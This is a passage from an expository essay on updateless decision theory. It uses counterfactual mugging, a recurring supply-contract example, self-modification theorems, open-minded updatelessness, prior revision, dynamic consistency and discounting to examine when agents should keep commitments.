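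This agent still uses what it sees, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white, and the agent gives the probability that each will be red and gets a logarithmic score for accuracy. If it only looks for the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls, it gives the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, as a Bayesian would. Similarly, an updateless supplier with the easygoing buyer ships only at 40 and averages 48. It ships at 150 only for the demanding buyer.

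UDT 1.0 can choose badly when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of choosing, tells it that this is the second try, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture, and it knows these payoffs throughout. If it thinks that it presses green on the other try with probability g, whatever it does now, it expects 10g dollars from green and 5(1 − g) dollars from red. It therefore presses red if g is below one third, and may do so on both tries and get only $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies covering both tries, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice.

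The trap works only if the agent is told which try it is on. If the two tries looked identical, they would count as a single observation with a single response, and UDT 1.0 would press green. For the same reason, the absent-minded driver problem is easy for an updateless agent that can randomise. Both exits look alike, so the agent has only one probability to choose, and the best value according to its prior is 2/3.

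The supply contract does not create this problem. If a UDT 1.0 supplier thinks it would ship at 40 with probability s, shipping at 150 has an expected value of 38s under its prior, and refusing has an expected value of 0. So it ships at 150 unless it is certain that it would default even at 40.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that a UDT 1.1 agent can find its best policy before it receives any input, and never has to calculate expected utility again as long as it remembers that policy. Both versions of UDT rely on what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a subroutine that estimates how each possible world would go if the agent had a given policy. Dai left how to design this subroutine as an open problem, although it carries out most of the decision process.

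An updateless agent will also carry out threats when doing so leaves it worse off. In LessWrong's example, Alice says that she will beat Bob up if he steals from her. If he then steals something small, a causal decision theorist would let it go, since revenge would now only leave her worse off. An updateless Alice carries out the threat, provided that people rarely steal from someone who would retaliate, so that she seldom has to do so. This policy is less attractive when both sides can make threats and each hurries to commit first.

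### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent that, unlike the farmer and the supplier, never had the chance to choose whether to enter the arrangement. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, has tossed a fair coin. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, which has smaller sums, Omega asks the agent for 10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 100, but only if the agent would have handed over the 10 after heads. The agent first learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed heads.

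Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45,

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Once Omega has asked, the payer loses 10 for certain and gets nothing for it. An updateless agent pays anyway. Nesov's own figures were $100 and $10,000, which make paying worth $4,950 beforehand.

Other agents would also agree to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong, an evidential agent would commit to paying at any time before it saw the coin, on the usual assumption that it considers its choice correlated with Omega's prediction. A causal agent would commit only before Omega made the copy or scan used for the prediction, because nothing it did after that could affect the prediction. Neither agent would pay if it first heard about the bargain after the coin had landed heads.

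LessWrong mentions an exception for an agent that suspects it might be the copy in Omega's simulation. If the agent gives this probability q and cares about the money its original would get, paying is worth 100q − 10(1 − q). That is positive when q is above 1/11, so the agent then has an ordinary reason to pay.

How much an updateless agent ignores its evidence depends on what the predictor does. Demski and colleagues imagine that Omega picks a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay only if that chance is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. Suppose instead that after tails Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged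 over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Then being willing to pay after any one run of tosses raises the expected reward by 50 times the probability of that run and costs at most 10 times that probability, so the agent should pay regardless of what it saw.

Demski and colleagues generalise from this. An updateless agent acts on an observation as a Bayesian would if its choice after that observation has a negligible effect on how likely each observation is and on how well it does after the others. This condition holds for the easygoing buyer but not for the demanding one.

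### Whether such an agent would want to change itself

*Understanding Trust* examines when an agent is self-endorsing. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. They had seen no published proof that updateless agents have this feature, and they offer several proofs, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

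In Demski and colleagues' model, some actions are self-modifying, meaning that they force the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways, whatever its policy prescribed before. Each self-modifying action has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside. A robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron, for example, can also pretend to. To find a policy's effective policy, one replaces each self-modifying action with its twin, changes the policy to include the responses the original action would have forced, and repeats this until no self-modification is left. They assume that this procedure always ends and can give only one result.

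Suppose a supplier's policy is to default at 150, but also to rewire itself at the signing so that it will ship at 150. Its effective policy is to perform the outward actions of rewiring at the signing and then ship at 150. An observer would see the same behaviour under either policy.

The theorem also assumes fairness: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Rewards and penalties can therefore depend on what an agent does, but not on how it comes to do it. A fair environment could penalize agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++. The theorem needs some assumption of this kind because an environment could otherwise penalize agents for staying as they are.

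An agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. By fairness, any policy with self-modifying actions has the same expected utility as its effective policy. The effective policy contains no self-modification and is among the policies the agent is choosing from, so the agent can always do as well without modifying itself.

"Strictly" matters because the theorem doesn't rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent. Fairness can also fail, for example if the buyer signs only after inspecting the supplier's circuits and finding a part that forces delivery. An updateless supplier would then install the part to get its 38.

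Demski and colleagues don't find this theorem very satisfying, because a UDT 1.1 agent makes one big choice and so has no later decision-maker to trust. They also think it isn't feasible to build a powerful agent that settles its response to every possible observation in one calculation, so real agents have to work out some responses later. They want a result that respects the Vingean principle, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's name for the idea that an agent should be able to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict in detail.

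UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it takes one decision at a time. But it can get stuck pressing red, and an agent that foresaw this would want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered separately, also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable. It comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what they wanted to prove.

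In their better theorem, the agent reasons about how it will decide. A finer version of the fairness assumption says that a self-modifying action has the same value as the corresponding action without the modification would have if the agent were already going to respond as the modification dictates. That value can't exceed the value of the best available pair of actions, one now and one at the other observation. If the agent expects to choose the best pair's action at the other observation anyway, it gains nothing by modifying itself to do so.

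This works only if a modification changes just one response and doesn't trigger further modifications. The agent must know that its later actions will come from UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what they will be. It must be certain that the best response at the other observation, judged alone, is also part of the best pair. It must also value "whatever I then find best" at least as highly as the best pair.

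Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle, and they call the limits on self-modification severe. The proof also requires an agent that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities, which is hard to arrange without contradiction. So the result for UDT 1.1 is solid but applies to an agent that nobody could build, and the results for UDT 1.0 rest on assumptions that a real agent probably wouldn't meet.

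### Who gets the benefit

Even a secure proof of self-endorsement wouldn't show that the agent does well in the situation it is actually in. In all-upside cases, updateless reasoning benefits the agent making the decision. In mixed-upside cases, the gain goes to other selves the agent might have been, which it no longer believes exist.

One way to tell the cases apart is to hold the chance outcomes fixed, such as the toss or the cost, and compare an agent that would keep the policy with one that wouldn't, assuming others can predict both perfectly.

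| Case | Agent that keeps the policy | Agent that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Gets help and returns it | Harvests alone |
| Newcomb's problem, taking one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Supply contract, cost 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Supply contract, cost 150 | −50 | 0 |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin lands tails | 100 | 0 |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin lands heads | −10 | 0 |

The harvest and Newcomb's problem are all-upside, and so is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before choosing. An agent that uses this knowledge takes both boxes whatever the prediction was. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that chooses as if it hadn't calculated the prediction takes one box and gets the million.

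Counterfactual mugging and the supply contract are both mixed-upside. In the contract, whether earning 60 when the cost is low justifies losing 50 when it is high depends on the prior. In all-upside cases, an observer who knew all the facts could confirm that the policy was beneficial. One could design a decision theory under which an agent gets the all-upside gains but refuses to pay Omega, so the strong case for one-boxing or returning a neighbour's help doesn't carry over to paying Omega.

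### The objection that the other world is unreal

Nesov anticipated the main objection and made it as strong as he could. He asks the reader to assume that the agent will never meet Omega again and that the coin is deterministic, so that even if there are many parallel worlds, it landed the same way in almost all of them. Practically nobody gets the 100, so the payer gives up real money for a self that it knows doesn't exist.

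The agent would have agreed to the bargain beforehand, but that doesn't justify paying Omega after heads, because it never actually agreed. If it refuses, as if it had made no commitment, it keeps its 10. Newcomb's problem is different because someone who takes only the closed box, as if they had committed to doing so, finds the money there.

A reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Many people would pay him, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is also a friend whose goodwill is worth having, and he spent his own $100. Neither is true of Omega, so the example supports paying Omega less than it seems to.

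The best reply to the objection is that someone choosing a policy for future decisions can only go by what they expect now. For muggings that nobody has set up yet, a policy of paying is worth 45 each time and a policy of refusing is worth 0, so even a causal decision theorist would choose to become a payer. When Omega later asks for the 10, the payer is carrying out a policy it adopted for its own benefit, when the 100 was still a real possibility, rather than doing a favour for an unreal person. The critic can say that refusing has the higher expected value now, but that assumes the act should be judged by the posterior, which is the question at issue.

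The reply works for future muggings but is much weaker when the coin has already landed. An agent that first thinks about policies when Omega is already standing in front of it has never been in a position where paying was worth 45 to it. It could consistently resolve to pay in every future mugging and still keep its 10 today. To show that it should pay today, the updateless theorist has to argue that it should choose by a prior it may never have acted on. The theorist also has to specify which prior, because an updateless agent whose prior already included the result of the toss would refuse too.

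The answer also depends on what else the prior contains. Another reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives 10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. With the smaller sums, suppose the agent will meet No-mega, whose reward is now 100, with probability p, and otherwise Omega. Paying is then worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An agent that has met Omega knows it didn't meet No-mega, but if it is fully updateless, its decision whether to pay must still depend on p.

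*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that this subject is easier to accept as cooperation with one's past self than as a theory of rational decision. The suggestion fits the supplier much better than Nesov's agent, whose past self had never heard of Omega. The supplier's past self weighed up the contract, valued the policy at 38 and obtained a signature on that basis.

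So an agent can consistently ship at 150 and refuse to pay Omega. A resolute agent keeps the plans it made, which it can identify from its own history alone. An updateless agent also keeps the plans it would have made, so it has to work out what it would have wanted before it learned anything, and its choices depend on how good its beliefs were at that point.

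## The view that commitments should bind but the prior may be revised

Those early beliefs are likely to be poor. An agent that has to find out what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to a huge number of possible worlds, nearly all of them nothing like the real one. As an agent updates, it gradually rules out the worlds that don't fit the evidence, whereas an updateless agent keeps all of them in its calculations.

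*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that supporters of updateless decision theories (UDTs) disagree about how early a prior the agent should use. On the strongest view, the agent should choose as it would have wanted to before anyone built it, in case someone reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. At that point it knew nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish, and it may not have known much of that either, because Dai's theory also has the agent ignore what it has since learned about mathematics. The essay argues that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Demski and colleagues are more sympathetic to updatelessness, but they too call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", since the agent's beliefs about unproved statements can be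 almost anything before it has had time to think.

One response is to keep the updateless way of choosing but let the agent replace its prior. The supplier still ships at a cost of 150 if the best policy includes shipping, but the best policy is now the one that looks best under the prior the supplier should have started with. It is difficult to say what may change the prior and when.

### The same coin every week

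*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tosses a coin once, the toss goes against the agent, and Omega asks for $100 that week and every week after because of the same toss. If the toss had gone the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted a payment. The agent can afford the payments, values every dollar equally and discounts later weeks enough to keep the totals finite.

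These are Nesov's original sums, so under the prior every payment, from the first to the hundredth, is worth $4,950 before discounting. An updateless agent therefore keeps paying, and after a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows never existed. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, which makes the world where Omega pays out mathematically impossible.

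Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. One reader of the essay thought it was no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and anyone who would accept that has no new reason to refuse in week 100. Another reader would pay forever if the mugging depended on a coin, but probably never if it depended on a digit of π, because a different digit would contradict other things they know.

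### Lizard World

His other example is better. Suppose the agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World rather than on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy matches an updating agent's. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks it for money.

With the smaller sums of 10 and 100, a policy of paying is worth 45 on Earth. If the prior probability of Lizard World is λ and the lizards' reward is L, paying is the better policy only if

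45(1 − λ) > λL.

When λ is one half, any reward above 45 makes the agent refuse Omega. When λ is one in a thousand, the reward has to exceed 44,955, but a broad prior may well include lizards that offer that much. The agent acts the same way even though it can see that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard.

Lizard World works like No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused Omega, but Demski uses it to make a point about learning. An updateless agent pays Omega, as people usually say, if its prior contains Omega's bargain and nothing else that bears on the choice. But a real agent would have had to learn that it was dealing with Omega. To do so it needs a broad prior, which will probably contain something like the lizards.

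Dai replied in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. Someone might start out confident that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. A reasonable prior would give both this God and the lizards very little probability. Dai thought that working out which priors are reasonable is a task for philosophy, and he doubted that it had much to do with learning. He also saw nothing wrong with paying Omega every week.

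Demski answered that the lizards are harder to get rid of than the God of the apples. An updating agent can find evidence against that God, and a teacher can correct the agent's estimates of what its acts are worth. Neither remedy changes the lizards' prior probability, which is all an updateless agent considers when weighing them. In Dai's example, though, the first remedy also fails, because a God who never intervenes before death leaves no evidence to find. The difference is clearer once a hypothesis has been refuted. An updating agent then drops it, whereas the lizards still influence an updateless agent that knows it is on Earth.

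Another reader objected that lizards matter only if they outweigh imaginary creatures with the opposite tastes. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but still doubted that everything would cancel out. He thought unreal worlds would often influence the agent's choices more than what it knew about its own world. A third reader proposed that an agent with limited computing power would do better to think about simpler and more probable worlds. That may well keep real agents from being misled by lizards, but only because the agents would never consider them.

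### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior would become if the agent updated it on everything it had observed by time n.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent at time t chooses updatelessly, but uses the prior P_f(t). The function f determines how much of the evidence this prior includes. Because f never decreases and grows without limit, the agent eventually takes every fact into account.

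Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, with t in weeks, and Omega announces the result of its single toss in week 1. In weeks 1 to 9 the agent still chooses by P₀, so it pays. From week 10 its prior includes the result of the toss and it refuses, having paid $900 in all. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the same agent would pay every time, because its prior would never include the latest toss. Demski wants roughly this behaviour, but Eventual Learning doesn't guarantee it, since an agent with f(t) = t also satisfies that condition and never pays.

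The other condition, Learning-UDT, is more demanding. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are optimal for an updateless agent with the prior Pₙ. This includes the original prior, P₀. The agent can't meet this condition in the weekly mugging, because paying forever is optimal under P₀ and refusing forever is optimal under P₁.

So an agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if its initial prior rules out such cases. Under such a prior, what the agent does in one possible world can't matter indefinitely to how well it does in another. Demski doesn't know whether anyone can construct a prior that does this and is still rich enough to learn about muggings. A critic he writes into his essay says that such a prior would be delusional unless reality also rules these cases out. Demski grants for the sake of argument that reality doesn't rule them out.

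Eventual Learning also has a drawback when a commitment lasts a long time. If the supplier learns a few days before shipping that the part will cost 150, it still ships, because the news is too recent to count. But if the contract is for one part every week, and the supplier learns in week 1 that every part will cost 150, then with the same f it ships nine times and stops. A buyer who foresees this won't sign for longer than nine weeks, even though each further week was worth 38 under the supplier's original prior. The supplier would therefore like to bind itself at the start, which means it isn't self-endorsing.

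Demski's critic makes this objection in general terms: an agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents wouldn't modify themselves too. He, Hsia and Rapoport later proved that they wouldn't, under strong assumptions. His other reply has held up better. An agent with a broad, ignorant prior may rewrite itself badly because it is ignorant, so its wish to be bound isn't strong evidence that binding is wise. The critic insists that an updateless agent gives up money in its own world only for a good reason, and Demski answers that "Prior reason" is not the same as "good reason".

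### Paying some of the time

Demski also sketches a compromise that he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. The agent chooses its policy as if the possible worlds in its prior were bargaining over it, and each world has to get something. In his example, Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. The agent chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of what it would end up with in the two worlds, which is Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems.

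| Payments | Final money if the toss favoured the agent | Final money if it didn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximised its expected money would pay all five times.

Demski calls this hand-wavy, and the result depends heavily on what happens if the bargaining fails. He assumes that both worlds then get nothing. But the self that Omega asks for money can refuse and keep its $500, and if each world gets $500 when bargaining fails, no payment leaves both better off, so the agent never pays. As Demski says, the world that gains from the mugging has nothing to offer the one that loses. He has to imagine that the payments are part of some larger deal between them.

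### What the other party takes into account

Eventual Learning lets the agent use a fact once it is old enough. Demski and colleagues describe a biased-coin mugging in which Omega asks for 10 if the final toss lands heads. Their example suggests that a fact's age is the wrong criterion. In this case, the agent should use the practice tosses if Omega's prediction takes them into account, and ignore them if Omega averages over all the tosses it might have seen.

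Judging by the prior and judging by the posterior can give very different results. Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads, which has a prior probability of 1/11, and Omega averages. By the prior, being willing to pay after such a run has an expected gain of about 4.5 and an expected loss of about 0.8. By the posterior, the expected gain is about 0.8 and the expected loss is about 9.2. An agent that satisfied Eventual Learning would refuse to pay once the practice tosses were old enough, which would be a mistake by its original prior.

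The same distinction applies to the supplier's market report. If both sides read the report before signing, the supplier should use it and turn the contract down after a warning, since always delivering is then worth −16. If the report arrives after signing, the supplier should ship even after a warning, because the buyer has already relied on what the supplier would do under any report.

Demski and colleagues hope to design an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever that helps it, which would limit the damage from a terrible prior. They don't yet know how to do this for mathematical beliefs, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its mind just by thinking. The approach also relies on the agent's beliefs about who is responding to its policy, so an agent that takes the lizards seriously thinks they are responding to it and still ignores what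 it has learned.

### Becoming aware of a new possibility

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider the narrower problem of an agent whose prior omits a relevant possibility. Such an omission is more likely if the agent hurried to commit before a rival did. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps its plan even if it later thinks of the missing possibility. An open-minded one assigns that possibility the prior probability it should have had, then follows the policy the agent should have committed to, as far as its past actions allow.

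Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can dare or swerve. One player, a predictor, moves first but has already worked out how the other, Alice, will respond. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would answer a dare with a dare, and otherwise dares. A "crazy" predictor always dares.

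Suppose first that Alice knows about both types and gives the crazy one prior probability p. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so this policy is worth −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1 every time. She should always dare if p is below 1/10, and swerve whenever the predictor dares if p is above 1/10.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare, confident that the predictor will swerve. But the predictor dares. This is impossible in her model of the game, so she starts to consider the crazy type. Her next move depends on her view of commitment. If she updates, she reasons that a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she swerves. If she is closed-minded, she dares as planned and crashes.

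If Alice is open-minded, she asks what p should have been before the game began. If the answer is 0.5, she swerves, because always daring would have been worth −5. If the answer is 0.05, she dares and gets −10, even though she is now sure that the predictor will not swerve. Revising the prior therefore differs from updating, because Alice uses the dare to learn what is possible but not to infer which possibility is real.

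The supplier with the overlooked export ban is in a similar position. If the ban should have had a prior probability of b, a promise to deliver whether the cost was 40, 150 or 400 would have been worth 38 − 338b, which is positive when b is below about 0.11. If the buyer would have insisted on delivery even under a ban, an open-minded supplier that settles on a b of 0.05 ships at a cost of 400 and loses 300. Gauthier would probably have released it from the promise. If the buyer would have signed without a promise to deliver under a ban, the best policy would have excused the supplier, so it needn't ship.

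### When a rival can exploit an open mind

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. Suppose she would set p above 1/10 once she thought of the crazy type. The predictor foresees that a dare will make her think of that type and then swerve, so it dares. She gets −1, whereas the same predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

| Alice's type | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
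|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded, always dares | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Open-minded, would set p above 1/10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, would set p below 1/10 | 0 | −10 | −10p |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the policy the agent then prefers does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have. They define a second kind of open-minded agent, which revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable. In Chicken, this agent always dares. If p should have been 0.5, its policy is worth −5 by its own revised prior, while another policy would have been worth −1. No agent can always be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal, and Macé and colleagues prefer optimality.

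This seems the right choice, and the word "exploitable" makes the loss sound worse than it is. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and had put p at 0.5, she would have planned to swerve when dared. The normal predictor would have dared, and she would still have got −1. She loses that point because she is cautious about crazy predictors, not because she learned about them late. She would have avoided the loss only if she had never learned about them.

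An adversary that chooses what to mention could do more harm. Suppose Alice gives equal probability to every type of predictor she can think of (the principle of indifference). An adversary can then raise p from 0 to 1/2 by describing one crazy type to her, and to 3/4 by describing two more. Macé and colleagues use indifference as a deliberately unrealistic example. They think it slightly more realistic for Alice to ask how predictors come to be the way they are, for instance through evolution, and how often that process would produce a crazy one. Merely hearing a type described would then affect p much less.

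### Learning which prior is right

Alice's revision adds something that was missing from her prior. Demski wants a more general permission to revise, and he argues for it with a thought experiment. Suppose people know exactly what they value, can build an updateless AI that pursues it, and only have to choose the AI's prior. They would want to give it their own prior, but they have only narrowed that down to two candidates. Judged by their true prior, an AI that hedged between the two would cause a catastrophe. The AI will be able to work out which candidate is the true one, and people would surely want it to use what it learned. Demski thinks people are in the same position themselves, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

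A reader objected that an updateless AI could do this already. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other would cost the AI $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. The updateless AI runs the computation and opens the right envelope without needing to revise anything, since that is the best policy by its prior.

Demski replied with the example of an AI that is unsure whether it should value puppies or rainbows. Each hypothesis has a probability of one half, and the AI will find out which is true. Rainbows are easier to make, so a world full of them is worth 100 if rainbows matter, while a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. The reader is right as long as each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true. But under some hypotheses, called "nosy neighbours", what happens in other possible worlds matters too. The table shows what each policy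 is worth if other worlds matter as much as the one in which the hypothesis is true.

| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

In the second case, the AI makes rainbows even after it finds out that it should value puppies. The other reader doubted that nosy hypotheses make sense. Demski readily grants that many of them don't, because his complaint is that a broad prior is full of nonsense that an agent can hardly clear out without learning. His argument is fairly convincing as a warning to anyone choosing a prior for a machine, but it is less clear that an agent could use it to decide which of its later changes of mind to trust.

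### Whether revising the prior can excuse any breach

Suppose the supplier decides, only after the cost turns out to be 150, that it should have put the chance of this at 0.6. Under that revised prior the promise was a miscalculation, so the supplier doesn't ship. If it can reason like this whenever shipping is expensive, it differs from a sophisticated supplier only in how it justifies not shipping. The buyer will foresee this reasoning and decline to sign.

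No outside force prevents the supplier from reasoning this way. Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, rejects the idea that an earlier self can bind a later one by making a resolution, which he compares to one agent yelling at another. He no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. If his future self follows something like it, he expects that will be because his future self thinks it is right. Anthony DiGiovanni, who debates the point with him, sees no independent reason to accept norms that bind an agent across time, and cares only about the real world. An open-minded agent likewise keeps a commitment only because it still judges, by its revised prior, that the commitment was good to make, so it matters a great deal how freely the agent may revise that prior.

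Macé and colleagues would let an agent revise its prior when it thinks of something new. This rules out the supplier's simplest excuse, because the supplier had thought of a cost of 150 before it signed. But they also want to allow for an agent that discovers better principles for setting priors, and Demski would let an agent revise its view of which prior is correct. A supplier that wanted to get out of its commitment could claim to have done either. One commenter on Demski's essay doubted that any general rule could separate safe revisions from unsafe ones, since someone might punish an agent for revising its prior just as Omega punishes it for updating.

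A principle for setting priors would have to restrain the supplier without preventing it from learning. Indifference wouldn't restrain it, because if a ban and no ban each get a probability of one half, the promise to deliver at any cost would have been worth −131, and the supplier could escape the promise by naming almost any disaster it had overlooked. Reverse Bayesianism would block the excuse above by holding the supplier to its old odds between 40 and 150, but it doesn't settle whether the supplier ships at 400.

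Demski suggests in passing that a coin is fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that settles near half heads and has no other pattern that he could exploit. The supplier would apply this by checking how often similar parts have cost 150. If they have done so about one time in five, a single expensive part is no reason to change the probability to 0.6. If they have done so three times in five, the supplier should revise its prior, even if this part costs 40. This is the most useful of the principles, but it gives little guidance about rare events such as export bans. It can also turn into ordinary updating, because an agent that replaced its prior with the observed frequency of heads would refuse to pay the Omega that averages over all the practice tosses, even though it should pay according to its original prior.

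Macé and colleagues favour a method that assigns a prior to any set of possibilities the agent might be aware of. If the supplier fixes the method before it signs, the cost it later observes can affect the prior only by making it aware of a new possibility. They warn that working out such priors will often take too much computation. They also acknowledge that the agent may come to reject the method itself, which would raise the original worry again.

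Even a perfect method would let the supplier cheat, because it can choose when to look for new possibilities. Suppose it searches its old assumptions for oversights when the cost is 150 but never when the cost is 40, and one search in three turns up a good reason not to have signed the contract. Each revision is correct on its own, but the buyer can count on delivery at 150 only two times in three. Alice's discovery has the same bias, though she isn't being dishonest, because she thinks of crazy predictors only after one has dared her. To keep the buyer's trust, the supplier would have to search just as hard when the cost is 40, or search before it signs.

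## The view that the objective or the update rule should prevent the conflict

Under the three views so far, an agent's plan may conflict with its later judgement, and the views differ on which the agent should follow. A designer can instead try to prevent this conflict through the choice of objective and update rule. This is most promising when the objective itself causes the conflict, as it did for the investor who dislikes variance. It is less promising for the supplier, whose conflict arises because a buyer responds to its policy.

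### Bayes' rule and doubtful signals

Economists express this aim as an axiom called dynamic consistency. Let f and g be two plans, and let fEg be the plan that follows f if the event E happens and g if it doesn't. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, require that the agent prefer f to g after learning E if and only if it preferred fEg to g before learning E. For example, a supplier that receives a warning should want to hold back if and only if adding "hold back after a warning" would have improved its original plan.

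Under some regularity conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates by Bayes' rule. Ghirardato published this result in 2002, and Noor and Yang (2026) recount it in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. But Bayes' rule requires a model of where a signal comes from, and an agent may not believe what it is told about the source.

Noor and Yang's own theorem covers agents with such doubts. They describe a source by the probability σ(s | ω) that it sends signal s in state ω. They list axioms that together force an agent to apply Bayes' rule to σ, then drop one of them, homogeneity. Under homogeneity only relative likelihoods matter, so making a signal ten times rarer in every state doesn't change what the agent concludes from it. An agent that satisfies the other axioms still uses Bayes' rule, but as if the probability of the signal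 were

τ · σ(s | ω) + (1 − τ) · ρ(s | ω),

where τ is its trust in the stated source and ρ is its idea of how the signal would arise otherwise.

After a warning from the market report, a trusting supplier puts the chance of the high cost at 0.69. Suppose instead that the supplier gives the report a one-half chance of being reliable and thinks an unreliable report would warn half the time at either cost. It then takes the chance of a warning to be 0.7 at the high cost and 0.3 at the low one, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and puts the chance of the high cost at 0.37. Delivery still looks worth about 19, so with the easygoing buyer it ships despite the warning. If a reliable report warned a tenth as often at either cost, the trusting supplier's estimate after a warning would still be 0.69, but the doubtful one's would be only 0.22. Noor and Yang compare this to getting an email from a work acquaintance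 who asks for money, a request so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam. The theorem assumes at least four states, but the formula works the same way with two.

The doubtful supplier updates by Bayes' rule under its own model and does not object to its plan, though someone who trusts the report will think the supplier underreacts.

### Discounting

Strotz's cure for inconsistent preferences over time was a constant rate of discount, with weights of the form k^t. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, instead gives a benefit t years away the weight 1/(1 + at). A benefit s years later than that then counts

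(1 + at) / (1 + a(t + s))

times as much as the earlier one. This ratio is close to 1 when both dates are far off and falls as they approach.

Suppose a buyer offers to pay either 100 on delivery or 120 a year later. A supplier with k = 0.9 prefers to wait however far away delivery is, because 0.9 × 120 = 108, which is more than 100. A hyperbolic supplier with a = 1 plans to wait if delivery is more than four years away. At five years, it compares 100/6, or 16.7, with 120/7, or 17.1. On the day of delivery, it compares 100 with 60 and takes the 100.

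A designer could also keep the hyperbolic weights but attach them to calendar dates. A supplier that started in 2026 would then keep its original weighting of 2031 against 2032, and would wait as planned. But its patience in 2031 would depend on the year someone happened to switch it on. Under a constant discount rate, it would weigh the two years the same way whatever its start date.

### Static and nested risk measures

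A risk measure turns an uncertain result into a single number that a firm can try to keep low or a regulator can cap. Suppose the supplier has a spare part to sell, and the market will be strong or weak with equal probability. In a strong market, the part sells for 100. In a weak market, the supplier can sell at once for 40, or wait and get 20 or 80 with equal probability. The supplier judges each plan by its average result in the worst half of cases.

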